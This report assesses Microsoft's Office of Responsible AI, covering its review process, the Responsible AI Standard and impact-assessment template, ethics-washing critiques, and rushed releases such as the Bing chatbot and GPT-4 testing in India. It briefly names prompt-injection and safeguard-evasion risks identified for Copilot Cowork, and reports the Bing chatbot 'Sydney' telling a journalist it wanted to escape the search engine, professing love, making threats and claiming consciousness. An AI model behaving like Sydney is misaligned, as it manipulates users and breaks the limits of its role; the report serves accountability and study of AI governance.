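# Assessments of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

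## What the Office does and how it reviews AI products

The Office of Responsible AI, a team Microsoft formed in 2019, writes the company's internal rules for artificial intelligence and reviews its riskier uses of the technology. Product teams must follow these rules, called the Responsible AI Standard, when they build and release AI systems. In its Sensitive Uses review, the Office examines individual systems that could seriously affect people's prospects, safety or rights.

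Some outsiders praise the Office for making its rules public. Others object in principle to self-regulation, in which a company writes, applies and enforces its own rules, or accuse Microsoft of ethics-washing, which means using public ethical commitments to gain trust or avoid regulation without accepting real constraints. Nearly all the evidence about how the Office works comes from Microsoft, chiefly from its annual transparency reports. It is good evidence of how the company designed the process, but weaker evidence of what happens when a reviewer and a product team disagree.

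### Origins and reporting lines

The Office grew out of Aether, an advisory committee whose name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the committee in 2016, according to the page *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website. It drew specialists in technology, ethics, law and policy from across the company. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for deciding which AI projects needed special scrutiny before deployment, and Aether at first reviewed those projects itself. The working group took novel cases to the full committee. When a case raised new questions, the committee consulted Microsoft's senior leadership, often presenting several options and their trade-offs.

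Aether helped create the Office in 2019, and Microsoft then moved several of the committee's functions there, including the Sensitive Uses review. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads the Office and is Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer. Aether still advises on new problems. In cross-company studies, it examined early versions of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-4 months before their general release. The Office is separate from the Ethics and Society team, which Microsoft eliminated in March 2023, and from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI that reviews frontier models.

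The Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, provides executive oversight and meets quarterly. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the Council's members as corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business. Division-level leaders work under them, and employees known as "champions" help colleagues in the product groups apply the Standard. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) identifies the vice presidents as the executives accountable for their groups' adherence to the rules. The business is therefore formally responsible for compliance, while the Office supplies the rules and much of the review.

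The board of directors is above the Council and follows the work through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Microsoft's documents differ on how direct this link is. In the 2026 report, Microsoft writes that its responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board through the committee. *Responsible AI*, a Microsoft article about the company's internal IT projects, makes the stronger claim that the Office "reports into" the board. The annual reports are more formal, and their wording fits regular briefings better than a chain of command.

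Nguyen (2024) reported in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* that Microsoft's responsible AI team had over 400 people, up from 350 in the middle of 2023. But Microsoft gives no head count for the Office itself in the 2026 report.

### The Standard from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018: transparency, accountability, inclusiveness, fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety. The Responsible AI Standard turns them into requirements for product teams. The first version dates from 2019, and Microsoft released version 2 to the public in June 2022. In 2023 the company added requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Over the next two years it issued further guidance on systems that retain information about their users and on agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

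The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring, and the first bans took effect in February 2025. To prepare, Microsoft surveyed its engineering teams about systems already on the market, had experts review the answers, and added new prohibitions to its own policies.

By 2025, Microsoft had added several layers of supplements to its 2022 rulebook. Over the following year, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite all of it, and Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws in the process. The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers, and divides it into models, platform services and applications. The Deployer Chapter is new and covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its own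 websites and products.

The Developer Chapter has two kinds of requirements. Core requirements apply to everything in a given layer, such as all applications. Scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a product includes an agent. A chatbot that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its user between sessions would have to meet the core requirements and also the new Sensitive Interactions Policy. That policy requires teams to use techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. Microsoft's separate policy for the most capable models, the Frontier Governance Framework, also connects to the Standard through scenario requirements.

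This design lets the Office change the rules for one scenario without revising the rest, and Microsoft plans to update the requirements regularly. An assessment of the 2022 text may therefore not apply to the current rules.

### One product's path to release

Copilot Cowork is an agent within Microsoft 365, the company's office software. A user describes a task in ordinary language, such as sending an email with attachments or arranging a meeting, and Cowork carries it out. It is one of the few products whose review Microsoft has described in any detail. That description, together with the company's general account of the review process, shows roughly what a team goes through.

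The process begins during design, when the engineering team registers its system in an internal workflow tool and names the champion who should review it. The team also answers a few factual questions. Software then applies a rule Microsoft wrote in advance and automatically assigns the project a set of requirements suited to its level of risk. This first decision depends on the team's own answers, so a mistaken or optimistic one could leave a product with requirements that are too light. Microsoft has added quality control to guard against poorly tailored assessments, though it does not explain in the report how the checks work. The team also completes an Impact Assessment, a form that records the system's intended uses, the people it affects and its possible benefits and harms. Champions review this form.

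A project goes to the Office for Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

- a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in an industrial workplace
- a restriction of human rights, as with computer vision in public spaces that could limit freedom of assembly.

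These are close to the criteria that Aether proposed in 2017, and Eric Horvitz's website describes the definition as "remarkably stable". However, the older wording requires a "significant probability" that use or misuse would cause the harm, while the wording in the annual reports requires only that a system could cause it. Taken literally, the newer test therefore covers more cases.

Cowork qualified for review because of its "agentic capabilities". Microsoft does not say which of the three criteria Cowork met, which suggests that a new kind of capability can in practice be enough to qualify a product for review. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find their weaknesses, identified the main risks: users persuading the agent to ignore its safeguards, hidden instructions in the material it reads, harmful output, and inaccuracy.

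The product team ran custom evaluations and then added protections to those already in Microsoft 365. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or modifies content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It works only within the user's existing access rights and refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" across the risk areas, but it gives no scores and does not say what it was comparing against.

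Before launch, a team completes a release assessment that documents the data its system uses, the potential harms and the measures against them. If a project involves generative AI or a sensitive use, experts from the Office, security, privacy and other teams examine it. Microsoft then released Cowork in stages, with an early-access programme in late March 2026 and general availability in June.

Copilot Health, which answers health questions using a person's medical records and data from wearable devices, also had a Sensitive Uses review, and the published account of it is fuller. The product team and the Office singled out two dangers: answers without a credible medical source, and answers given before the system had enough information about the user. For example, a person who mentions calf pain may leave out a recent long-haul flight. In response, the team prioritized credible sources and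 designed the product to ask follow-up questions. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians helped evaluate it before Microsoft opened it to selected American adults in May 2026.

### Advice, conditions and refusals

It is harder to establish whether the Office can stop a release. Much of Microsoft's language describes an advisory role. In the 2025 report, the Office "advises teams across the company" and its Sensitive Uses staff provide "hands-on counseling". In the article on internal projects, Microsoft compares the Office to a compass and says the Council's hands are "on the steering wheel".

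The advice can carry conditions, though. A Sensitive Uses review ends in requirements, which Microsoft says often go beyond the Standard. For example, the team reviewed Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiology report. To meet the resulting requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and made sure that a radiologist had to review and sign each draft before it could enter a patient's record. Microsoft also says a project is ready to go live once it has cleared all its requirements and reviews, so an unresolved review should delay a launch.

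The Office can also rule out whole categories of use in advance. In its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary reporting scheme, Microsoft says the Office defines and periodically updates a list of "restricted uses". Under the Deployer Chapter, a deployment in a restricted category cannot proceed. Microsoft describes the list more loosely in the filing, as uses subject to specific restrictions, so some entries may not be complete bans.

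There is some evidence that Microsoft has refused AI work. Sensitive Uses reviews have led the company to decline or limit customer engagements, according to Eric Horvitz's website, which also lists "potential gating" among the purposes of the original process. Biometric Update, in *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, relayed a similar claim from a 2023 Microsoft report that the company had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Both accounts come from people who had a stake in the process. Both attribute the refusals to the company, and it is unclear whether the Office made the decisions or recommended them.

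The 2026 report does not resolve this. It describes who identifies risks, who tests for them and who puts protections in place, but not who makes the final decision to release a product, or what happens if a vice president wants to ship one that the Office considers unready. As far as the documents show, the Office can attach conditions to a release and prohibit certain uses. It may also have the power to veto a launch over the objections of the business, but Microsoft has not documented one.

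### Review volumes

Microsoft discloses more about how much reviewing it does. It reported nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, against more than 1,300 in calendar year 2024. Over the same twelve months it received more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases, roughly a quarter of the more than 1,900 received since 2019. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. Some Sensitive Uses cases may also be counted as generative AI reviews, since many concern generative AI.

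The larger figure equals about ten cases every working day. Reviewers can hardly give each case the attention that Copilot Health received, so the automatic routing at the start of the process is even more important.

Microsoft does not state in its 2026 report how many releases its reviewers refused, delayed or changed, so the review totals don't show how much the process affected products. A process that sent back one in five products could produce the same totals as one that approved everything. It is also unclear what Microsoft counted, because it describes the figure of nearly 2,500 variously as reviews, releases and cases submitted for guidance. The case studies show that products do change before launch, but Microsoft chose them, and the products in them reached users.

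Microsoft can produce outcome figures of this kind. In the same report, it discloses that its Security Response Center, which investigates reported flaws, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases, 28% of which turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Microsoft publishes no such breakdown for the Sensitive Uses review.

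## What publishing the Standard and the assessment template achieved

In June 2022, Microsoft published version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard. It also released the template that product teams fill in for an Impact Assessment, a guide to completing it, and a collection of Transparency Notes, which describe for customers what the company's core AI services can and cannot do. Microsoft wrote in its launch post that it wanted to share what it had learned and invite feedback. Most companies at the time published only high-level principles, so it was unusual for outsiders to be able to read the rules that a large developer's engineers worked under.

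### From principles to requirements

Microsoft divided its six principles into 17 numbered goals, and each goal into requirements. The first of the five Accountability goals, A1, covers impact assessment. In requirement A1.1, Microsoft tells teams to assess a system's impact on people, organisations and society "by completing an Impact Assessment early in the system's development", typically when they define the product vision, and to record it on the Office's template.

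The Standard attaches specific tasks to the principle of accountability, which a company could otherwise endorse without changing anything its engineers do. A1.1 requires them to complete an assessment at a set time and on a set form, so a reviewer can later check whether the form exists and when the team wrote it. Under A1.2, the team must also get the required approvals before development starts. Under A1.3, it must revisit the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

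Publication also let outsiders see how much the rules leave to the teams. Teams write their own "Responsible Release Criteria", including any minimum performance they set for different demographic groups. Under requirement A5.7, if a system falls short of its criteria for human oversight, the team must work out a plan with its reviewers, and with the Office if the system is a sensitive use, for managing the gap until the team can close it. A5.7 does not require the team to delay the release. A3.7 is firmer. When the evidence does not support an intended use, the team must stop advertising that use and tell current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

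### The Impact Assessment, part by part

In the accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) takes an invented product team through the template's five sections. The team is building the Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System (HEROS), which predicts how long patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds and administrators can schedule nurses' shifts. Its training data comes from a single hospital and covers medical histories, types of surgery, lengths of stay and past staffing.

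**System information.** In the template's opening section, Microsoft (2022) asks for the system's purpose and features, its release dates, the places and languages it will serve, and the people who will review the assessment. The team also lists the intended uses, which are the ones it is designing and testing for. To find them, the HEROS team brainstorms everything people might do with the system and sorts the results. Bed allocation and shift scheduling are intended uses. Two more are "unsupported": an insurer could refuse to pay for a stay longer than predicted, and hospital staff could deny patients treatment because the system forecast a full ward. A staff member who hacked in to change nurses' shifts would be misusing the system. The team decides that all five are Sensitive Uses and submits HEROS for review.

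The team completes the intended uses section of the template once for each use. It gives evidence that the system solves the problem, lists the people affected with the possible benefits and harms to each, and identifies groups at risk of unfair treatment. It also uses multiple-choice scales to rate the technology's maturity, the difficulty of the task, the role of humans and the complexity of the setting.

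One member of the HEROS team suggests that patients are the end users. A colleague objects that staff operate the system, while patients are the people it makes predictions about. The team then separates emergency patients from those with scheduled surgery, because the model may predict less accurately for emergencies, where medical histories can be missing. A scheduled patient might benefit from arranging childcare in advance, but might recover badly if the system assigned beds without human approval, or if staff misread a prediction and allowed too short a stay. The team also notes that patients on low incomes may have had short hospital stays for financial reasons. A model that learned from those records could predict short stays for similar patients even when they were seriously ill, and so reduce their access to a bed.

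In the adverse impact section, the team records restricted and unsupported uses, known limitations, predictable failures and possible misuse, and checks the system against the three Sensitive Use criteria. Microsoft suggests in its guide that teams imagine "a very negative news story" about their product. The insurer's refusal to pay belongs in this section. It may be the worst outcome on the HEROS list, but once the team classes it as unsupported, it falls outside what the team designs and tests for. The Sensitive Uses review is then where someone is most likely to deal with it.

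Under data requirements, the team describes the data it needs and judges whether existing data sets are suitable. Microsoft gives the example of a length-of-stay model built on data from British hospitals, which developers should retrain before using it in another country.

In the final part, "Summary of impact", the team gathers the harms it has found, matches each to a goal in the Standard and proposes a remedy. For low-income patients, it considers two fairness goals, F1 on quality of service and F2 on the allocation of resources, and picks F2 because HEROS allocates beds. It plans to compare how the system performs for this group and for others, and to rethink the design if it finds a disparity. The team does not say how large a disparity would be too large. It then marks which of the 17 goals apply and obtains sign-off. At minimum, the product manager must verify that the assessment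 is complete.

HEROS is a teaching example, and a busy team's real assessment could be much thinner. Goal A1 does not require completed assessments to be published, so it gives outsiders no way to check. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes a stricter rule in Canada, where federal institutions must publish the results of their own algorithmic impact assessments.

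### Reception and use outside Microsoft

The first reactions were favourable. Sharon Goldman, writing for the technology news site VentureBeat in the week of the release, quoted two specialists who praised the Standard for being concrete. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman said it had moved "from ethical concerns to management practices, software engineering workflows and documentation requirements". Abhishek Gupta, of Boston Consulting Group and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, called it a "much-needed breath of fresh air" because practitioners could act on it.

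Both also found gaps. Shneiderman wanted audit trails, independent oversight, public reporting of incidents, and openness about Microsoft's internal project reviews. Gupta thought the environmental impact of AI systems deserved more attention, and predicted that other firms would take similar steps within a year. Their praise was for the quality of the document, since neither could yet know what effect publishing it would have.

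Johnson and Heidari came closer to testing the template. In March 2023 they divided 38 students in an AI ethics course into teams, and each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team had one 80-minute class to assess an imaginary video chatbot, either a general-purpose product or one that screened job candidates. Fourteen students used Microsoft's template, and the rest used one from the Canadian government or the US Chief Information Officers Council.

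The template seems to have directed the students' attention. After the exercise, five students who had used Microsoft's version, which explicitly mentions stereotyping, listed it among their top concerns, and no one in the other groups did. Average concern about generative AI in the Microsoft group rose from 3.86 to 4.29 on a five-point scale, and seven of the 14 students became more worried. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and described their figures as suggestive. They also had no group that discussed the chatbot without a template, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the product for an hour.

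One student wrote that the Microsoft form, "while good at identifying harms", was not very helpful in suggesting mitigations. Another noted that the result would depend on the reliability and creativity of whoever filled it in. The first complaint deserves less weight because the students received the template without the guide, which contains Microsoft's prompts for mitigating harms. Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot also found that parts of all three templates did not fit a product with no fixed use. The guide might not have solved this problem, because in it Microsoft advises teams with such products to list "one or a few examples" of possible uses, which leaves most uses unexamined. The rebuilt Standard's separate requirements for models, platform services and applications may suit these products better.

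An older endorsement cannot be evidence about what publishing the Standard and the template achieved, because it appeared in February 2021, sixteen months before their release. It is a case study of Microsoft's responsible AI programme by the World Economic Forum and Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, summarised in the Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021). The researchers praised Microsoft's combination of central teams and local champions, and listed Impact Assessments among the tools that help teams consider a product's consequences. They also found that Microsoft had adopted, or begun to adopt, most of the practices the Markkula Center recommended. They credited the company's processes with the emphasis on privacy and consent in several products, but wrote only that those products "might have been designed in a less responsible way"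 otherwise. The study is a sympathetic account of the programme's design, written with Microsoft's cooperation, and the headline of the Markkula Center's own notice, *Ethics Center, WEF, Microsoft Partner to Model Responsible Tech* (2021), describes the company as a partner.

Researchers have since cited the template and, in at least one case, adapted it. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, list a "Responsible AI impact assessment template" among a few state-of-the-art examples, as background to their own design for a simpler summary card. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, drew on Microsoft's template and several government ones to draft a form for industry researchers, whose work may have no definite use yet. They revised it with 16 specialists and 25 researchers from 12 companies, then had 15 research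 interns try it for a week.

That is real influence on the design of another tool, but it stayed close to Microsoft. Barocas and Vaughan work at Microsoft Research, and Deng was an intern there during the project. Neither paper documents an outside company that adopted Microsoft's template and changed a product as a result. Most of the evidence that these documents changed anyone's practice comes from Microsoft and concerns its own products.

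The strongest recent claim of wider influence comes from Batya Friedman and David Hendry, professors at the University of Washington, who nominated Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, for an alumni award. They credited her with "influencing professional standards and responsible AI practices" at technology organisations of all sizes, in a letter quoted in the University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026). Friedman and Hendry know the field well, but they mentored Ballard when she was a graduate student, and they have ties to the template too. In a reference guide to the Standard's academic sources, Microsoft credits their 2019 book, *Value Sensitive Design*, with the structure of the template's stakeholder analysis, including the distinction between people who use a system and people whom it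 affects indirectly. Nominating letters are also written to praise, and the quoted passage names no organisation that changed its practice. The letter is better evidence that academic ideas reached Microsoft than that Microsoft's methods spread elsewhere.

### The ethics-washing charge

In the Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019), Ben Wagner, then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, described ethics-washing as "a new form of self-regulation without calling it that by name". The legal scholar Elettra Bietti developed the criticism in philosophical terms in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), which describes "ethics" as a word that people have weaponised to support deregulation, self-regulation and hands-off governance, and that the public increasingly associates with a shallow appearance of good behaviour.

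Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) explain in *Owning Ethics* how this could happen inside a well-meaning company. They interviewed people working on ethics in the technology industry, including the "ethics owners" whom companies make responsible for it, and concluded that these people's commitment to ethics risked "being absorbed within" older industry beliefs in meritocracy, technical solutions and markets.

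Together, these works support an argument that applies even if the Office's staff write careful rules and believe in them. Microsoft still decides what the rules say, whether a product meets them and what happens if it does not, yet legislators who see 17 goals and a detailed template may conclude that the industry needs less regulation. All three works predate the Standard's release in June 2022, so applying them to it is an inference, though a reasonable one.

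Microsoft's decision on facial analysis is the best evidence against the charge, because a company that wanted only to appear ethical would have had little reason to withdraw features it was already selling. When it published the Standard, Microsoft announced that it was retiring features of its Azure Face service designed to infer people's emotions, gender, age and other attributes. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, doubts about whether such inferences hold across regions and demographic groups, and privacy concerns. It also linked the decision to the Standard's requirement that a system be fit for its purpose. In the assessment guide, Microsoft similarly warns that a picture of someone smiling does not reveal their internal state.

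The decision was narrower than some of the coverage implied. Microsoft ruled out "open-ended API access" to emotion recognition, meaning a general service that any developer could build into a product. It kept selling facial recognition, which identifies people, but after a transition period restricted it to approved customers and uses. It did not say how much revenue it was giving up. Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at Gartner, told Goldman that Microsoft was probably dropping the features because it could not control how customers used them. That explanation is less flattering, but the constraint is still real, and an impact assessment should lead a firm to stop selling a tool if it cannot prevent harmful uses.

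Another case in the launch post is more ambiguous, because Microsoft responded only after outsiders had found the problem. In March 2020, academic researchers found that speech recognition products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft admitted that its pre-release testing had not adequately covered the diversity of speech. It brought in a sociolinguist, tried to collect more data, and wrote the lessons into the Standard's fairness goals.

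The critics' strongest point is the lack of outside enforcement. In 2022 Shneiderman found independent oversight missing, among other things, and the published requirements leave it to a team's reviewers to decide what happens when a system misses its targets. Nine months after publishing the Standard, Microsoft eliminated its separate Ethics and Society team, which gave critics a further reason to doubt that internal commitments would last. In the launch post, Microsoft said that laws had not caught up with AI and that it had a responsibility to act in the meantime. As Goldman noted, the company had also pushed for legislation on facial recognition, which fits poorly with the idea that it published rules simply to avoid regulation.

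Some scholars warn against making the accusation too broadly. Bietti herself criticises "ethics bashing", the habit of treating all ethical work as a cover for something else. *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) found that companies vary considerably in how they use ethics, so a critic needs evidence about the particular firm. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) adds that criticising AI can let people avoid their own responsibility for the values it embodies.

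At least one of the Standard's rules accompanied the withdrawal of a product feature, so the evidence does not support the claim that the rules were empty. It does support the narrower claim that outsiders could not make Microsoft follow them. Publication gave critics a precise text to compare with Microsoft's conduct, which was useful, though weaker than a means of enforcement. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so critics now need access to the current rules to make that comparison. A summary of its chapters in an annual report would not let them examine the new requirements as closely as they could examine A1.1 or A5.7.

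## Releases under competitive pressure

In February 2023, eight months after publishing the Standard, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within days, the chatbot told a journalist that it loved him. Critics said Microsoft had rushed the release to beat Google and had set aside its rules when they interfered with a launch. Reporters obtained internal recordings, memos and emails, so outsiders can test this criticism more closely than most.

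### The contest with Google

On the day of the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that Google was the "800-pound gorilla" of search. He hoped Microsoft's work would make Google "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He was boasting that a small competitor had unsettled the dominant one, and later attributed the remark to exuberance. At the same launch, Microsoft said that it had built in safeguards against harmful content and that its work with OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, followed its AI principles. Nadella's remark shows how much he wanted to win, but it is not evidence that anyone skipped a check.

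Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (March 2023). By then the company had invested $11 billion in OpenAI. Platformer had also obtained a recording of what an executive told his staff about four months before the launch, which is better evidence of haste than Nadella's boast.

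### The end of the Ethics and Society team

The recording was about the Ethics and Society team, which worked directly with product designers. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It created a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. A former member told Platformer that colleagues would read the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how the principles applied and wrote rules where none existed.

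In October 2022 Microsoft reorganised the team, leaving it with about seven people. John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, told staff on a call that the pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very very high" to move OpenAI's latest models "into customers hands at a very high speed", and that much of the team would therefore move elsewhere in the company. One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products had already done to society. Montgomery declined, saying "the pressures remain the same". He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving", with more of its work to take place inside the product teams.

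Microsoft's leaders were already demanding speed before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so they were not simply reacting to the public race that ChatGPT's success set off.

The team's work on Bing Image Creator shows that it could raise a problem but could not insist on its own remedy. The tool, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions, reached a handful of test countries that October. In a memo, the team had warned that a prompt containing just an artist's name and a medium produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where users who searched for an artist could buy that person's work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before the test launch. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool in response to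 the memo and that its responsible AI team had done further work. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes.

On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team, amid layoffs of 10,000 people across the company. One of them said the decision had exposed both the business and human beings to risk. Fortune (2023) wrote that it was easy to see the layoffs as "the removal of bothersome friction at a time of manic competition".

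Microsoft replied that it had spent six years adding people responsible for putting its principles into practice, both in the Office and across its product teams. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought Microsoft had abandoned the work, and Platformer counted three groups still doing it. It is a weaker reply to the team's complaint about losing a central group that could question a design without having to ship it. Specialists inside a product team may know the product better, but their managers also have launch dates to meet.

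### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a search chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. The bot's code name was Sydney. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 that the bot was misbehaving, and that Microsoft later confirmed it was a precursor of the new Bing.

OpenAI cautioned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Microsoft's ethicists and other employees had written, months before the launch, that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The newspaper also quoted an internal email in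 which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. This was one executive's opinion, not company policy, but it is very close to what the critics accuse Microsoft of believing.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. In a document for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said that before the release it had red-teamed the model extensively with OpenAI, followed by "numerous rounds" on the chatbot itself. Some testers attacked it, while others used it as an ordinary person might and looked for problems.

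They did not stop the bot from behaving strangely. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked with it at length and asked about Carl Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow self". The bot told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that his marriage was unhappy. Other users reported that it made threats and claimed to be conscious. Roose had steered the conversation toward unusual topics, but it was easy to foresee that a curious journalist would do so, and his questions were not especially hostile.

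About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn meaning one question and one reply. It also reduced the bot's ability to express emotions. It then relaxed the limits in stages, eventually to 30 turns per session.

On 14 March, the day OpenAI publicly announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running on an early version of the model from the start, GeekWire reported. Users had been using an unreleased model for five weeks without Microsoft telling them.

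Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president for consumer marketing, defended this approach. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios that February. "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticised it and argued that developers should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

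Mehdi had a point, because people use a chatbot in more ways than testers will think of, and a small preview limits the damage while the company learns. "Fully tested" is also a hard standard to meet for a product that can discuss anything. But public testing works as a safety measure only if someone reads the complaints, and Microsoft had already tested Sydney with people, in India and elsewhere, without learning enough from it. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who ran Bing, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had operated in several markets for a year and had drawn "literally zero" complaints of this kind. He later conceded, Semafor reported, that his team's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints.

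Parakhin's admission also affects how serious the fault was. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* inferred from the tests in India and Indonesia that Microsoft knew about the flaws and launched anyway. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* pointed to the earlier complaints and questioned the ethics of such an early release. If Parakhin was right, the people launching Bing had access to the complaints but missed them, which was careless rather than reckless. OpenAI's reported warning weakens that defence, although it was a general warning about an inconsistent model, not one about Sydney's behaviour in long conversations.

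Microsoft deserves credit for making the repair quickly, but the speed also counts against it, because a fix that took only days could have been in place at launch. The fix was a crude cap on the number of turns. Microsoft could have launched with that cap and raised it as evidence came in, with little drawback beyond a less impressive demonstration.

### GPT-4 in India and the Deployment Safety Board

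A separate, more serious allegation is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India before the February launch, without a safety review it had agreed to carry out.

The joint Deployment Safety Board was responsible for that review. Microsoft says in its summit document that it and OpenAI established the board's processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation". The two companies agree on levels of capability that trigger a review, which must take place before a model's first release or before either company builds it into a product. Their teams prepare a file for the board showing how they identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing on the Responsible AI Standard, OpenAI's own experience and sometimes outside evaluations. Microsoft then also reviews the finished product, where it can add protections that the model alone lacks.

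The allegation became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told The New York Times that some staff believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it, and its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and predicted that readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed.

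In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added named witnesses in The New Yorker, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. As Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, was leaving a meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early model there before completing a required safety review, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned this in many hours of briefing the directors. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

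Microsoft has since reversed its denial and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. Kokotajlo's colleagues were therefore right that the test took place, and the early impression that he had little to reveal now looks mistaken. Madhyamam also relays a claim that OpenAI had advised against the test, but states that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time. If both are correct, the advice must have come from people below the leadership. It is unclear how many users received answers from GPT-4, or why the test went ahead before the review.

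No published source connects this episode with the forum complaint of November 2022, though the two are easy to confuse. Microsoft said the chatbot it began testing in India in 2020 used earlier models, and a rude answer does not prove which model produced it. But Microsoft's account is less credible now that the company has had to correct a statement about which models it ran in India.

The confirmation also changes how to read Microsoft's statement in its summit document that it had used the joint review for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". The statement can be literally true, since the board could have reviewed the model at another time. But a British official reading it in 2023 would hardly have guessed that some version of GPT-4 had reached the public before the board's review.

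Another model bypassed the Deployment Safety Board in April 2024, when researchers working for Microsoft in Beijing published the language model WizardLM-2 without the safety tests that company policy required. Microsoft took it down. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* relayed an employee's explanation that the board had to approve any model before publication. The year before, Microsoft had described a narrower remit, in which only models above certain levels of capability needed a joint review. Microsoft enforced the rule this time, but only after the model was out, and withdrawing a model does not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

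### The Copilot Designer complaint

In the winter of 2023-24, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tried to get another product withdrawn, the image generator Copilot Designer. He had been testing it in his own time. CNBC reported in March 2024 that he had found it producing violent and sexualised images, sometimes in response to harmless prompts, as well as pictures of copyrighted characters.

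Jones first reported the problem inside Microsoft in December 2023, and the company referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powered the product. When OpenAI didn't answer, he posted an open letter asking it to withdraw the model. He said Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, which he did. He wrote to US senators in January. In March he wrote to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and to Microsoft's board. He asked the board for an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents.

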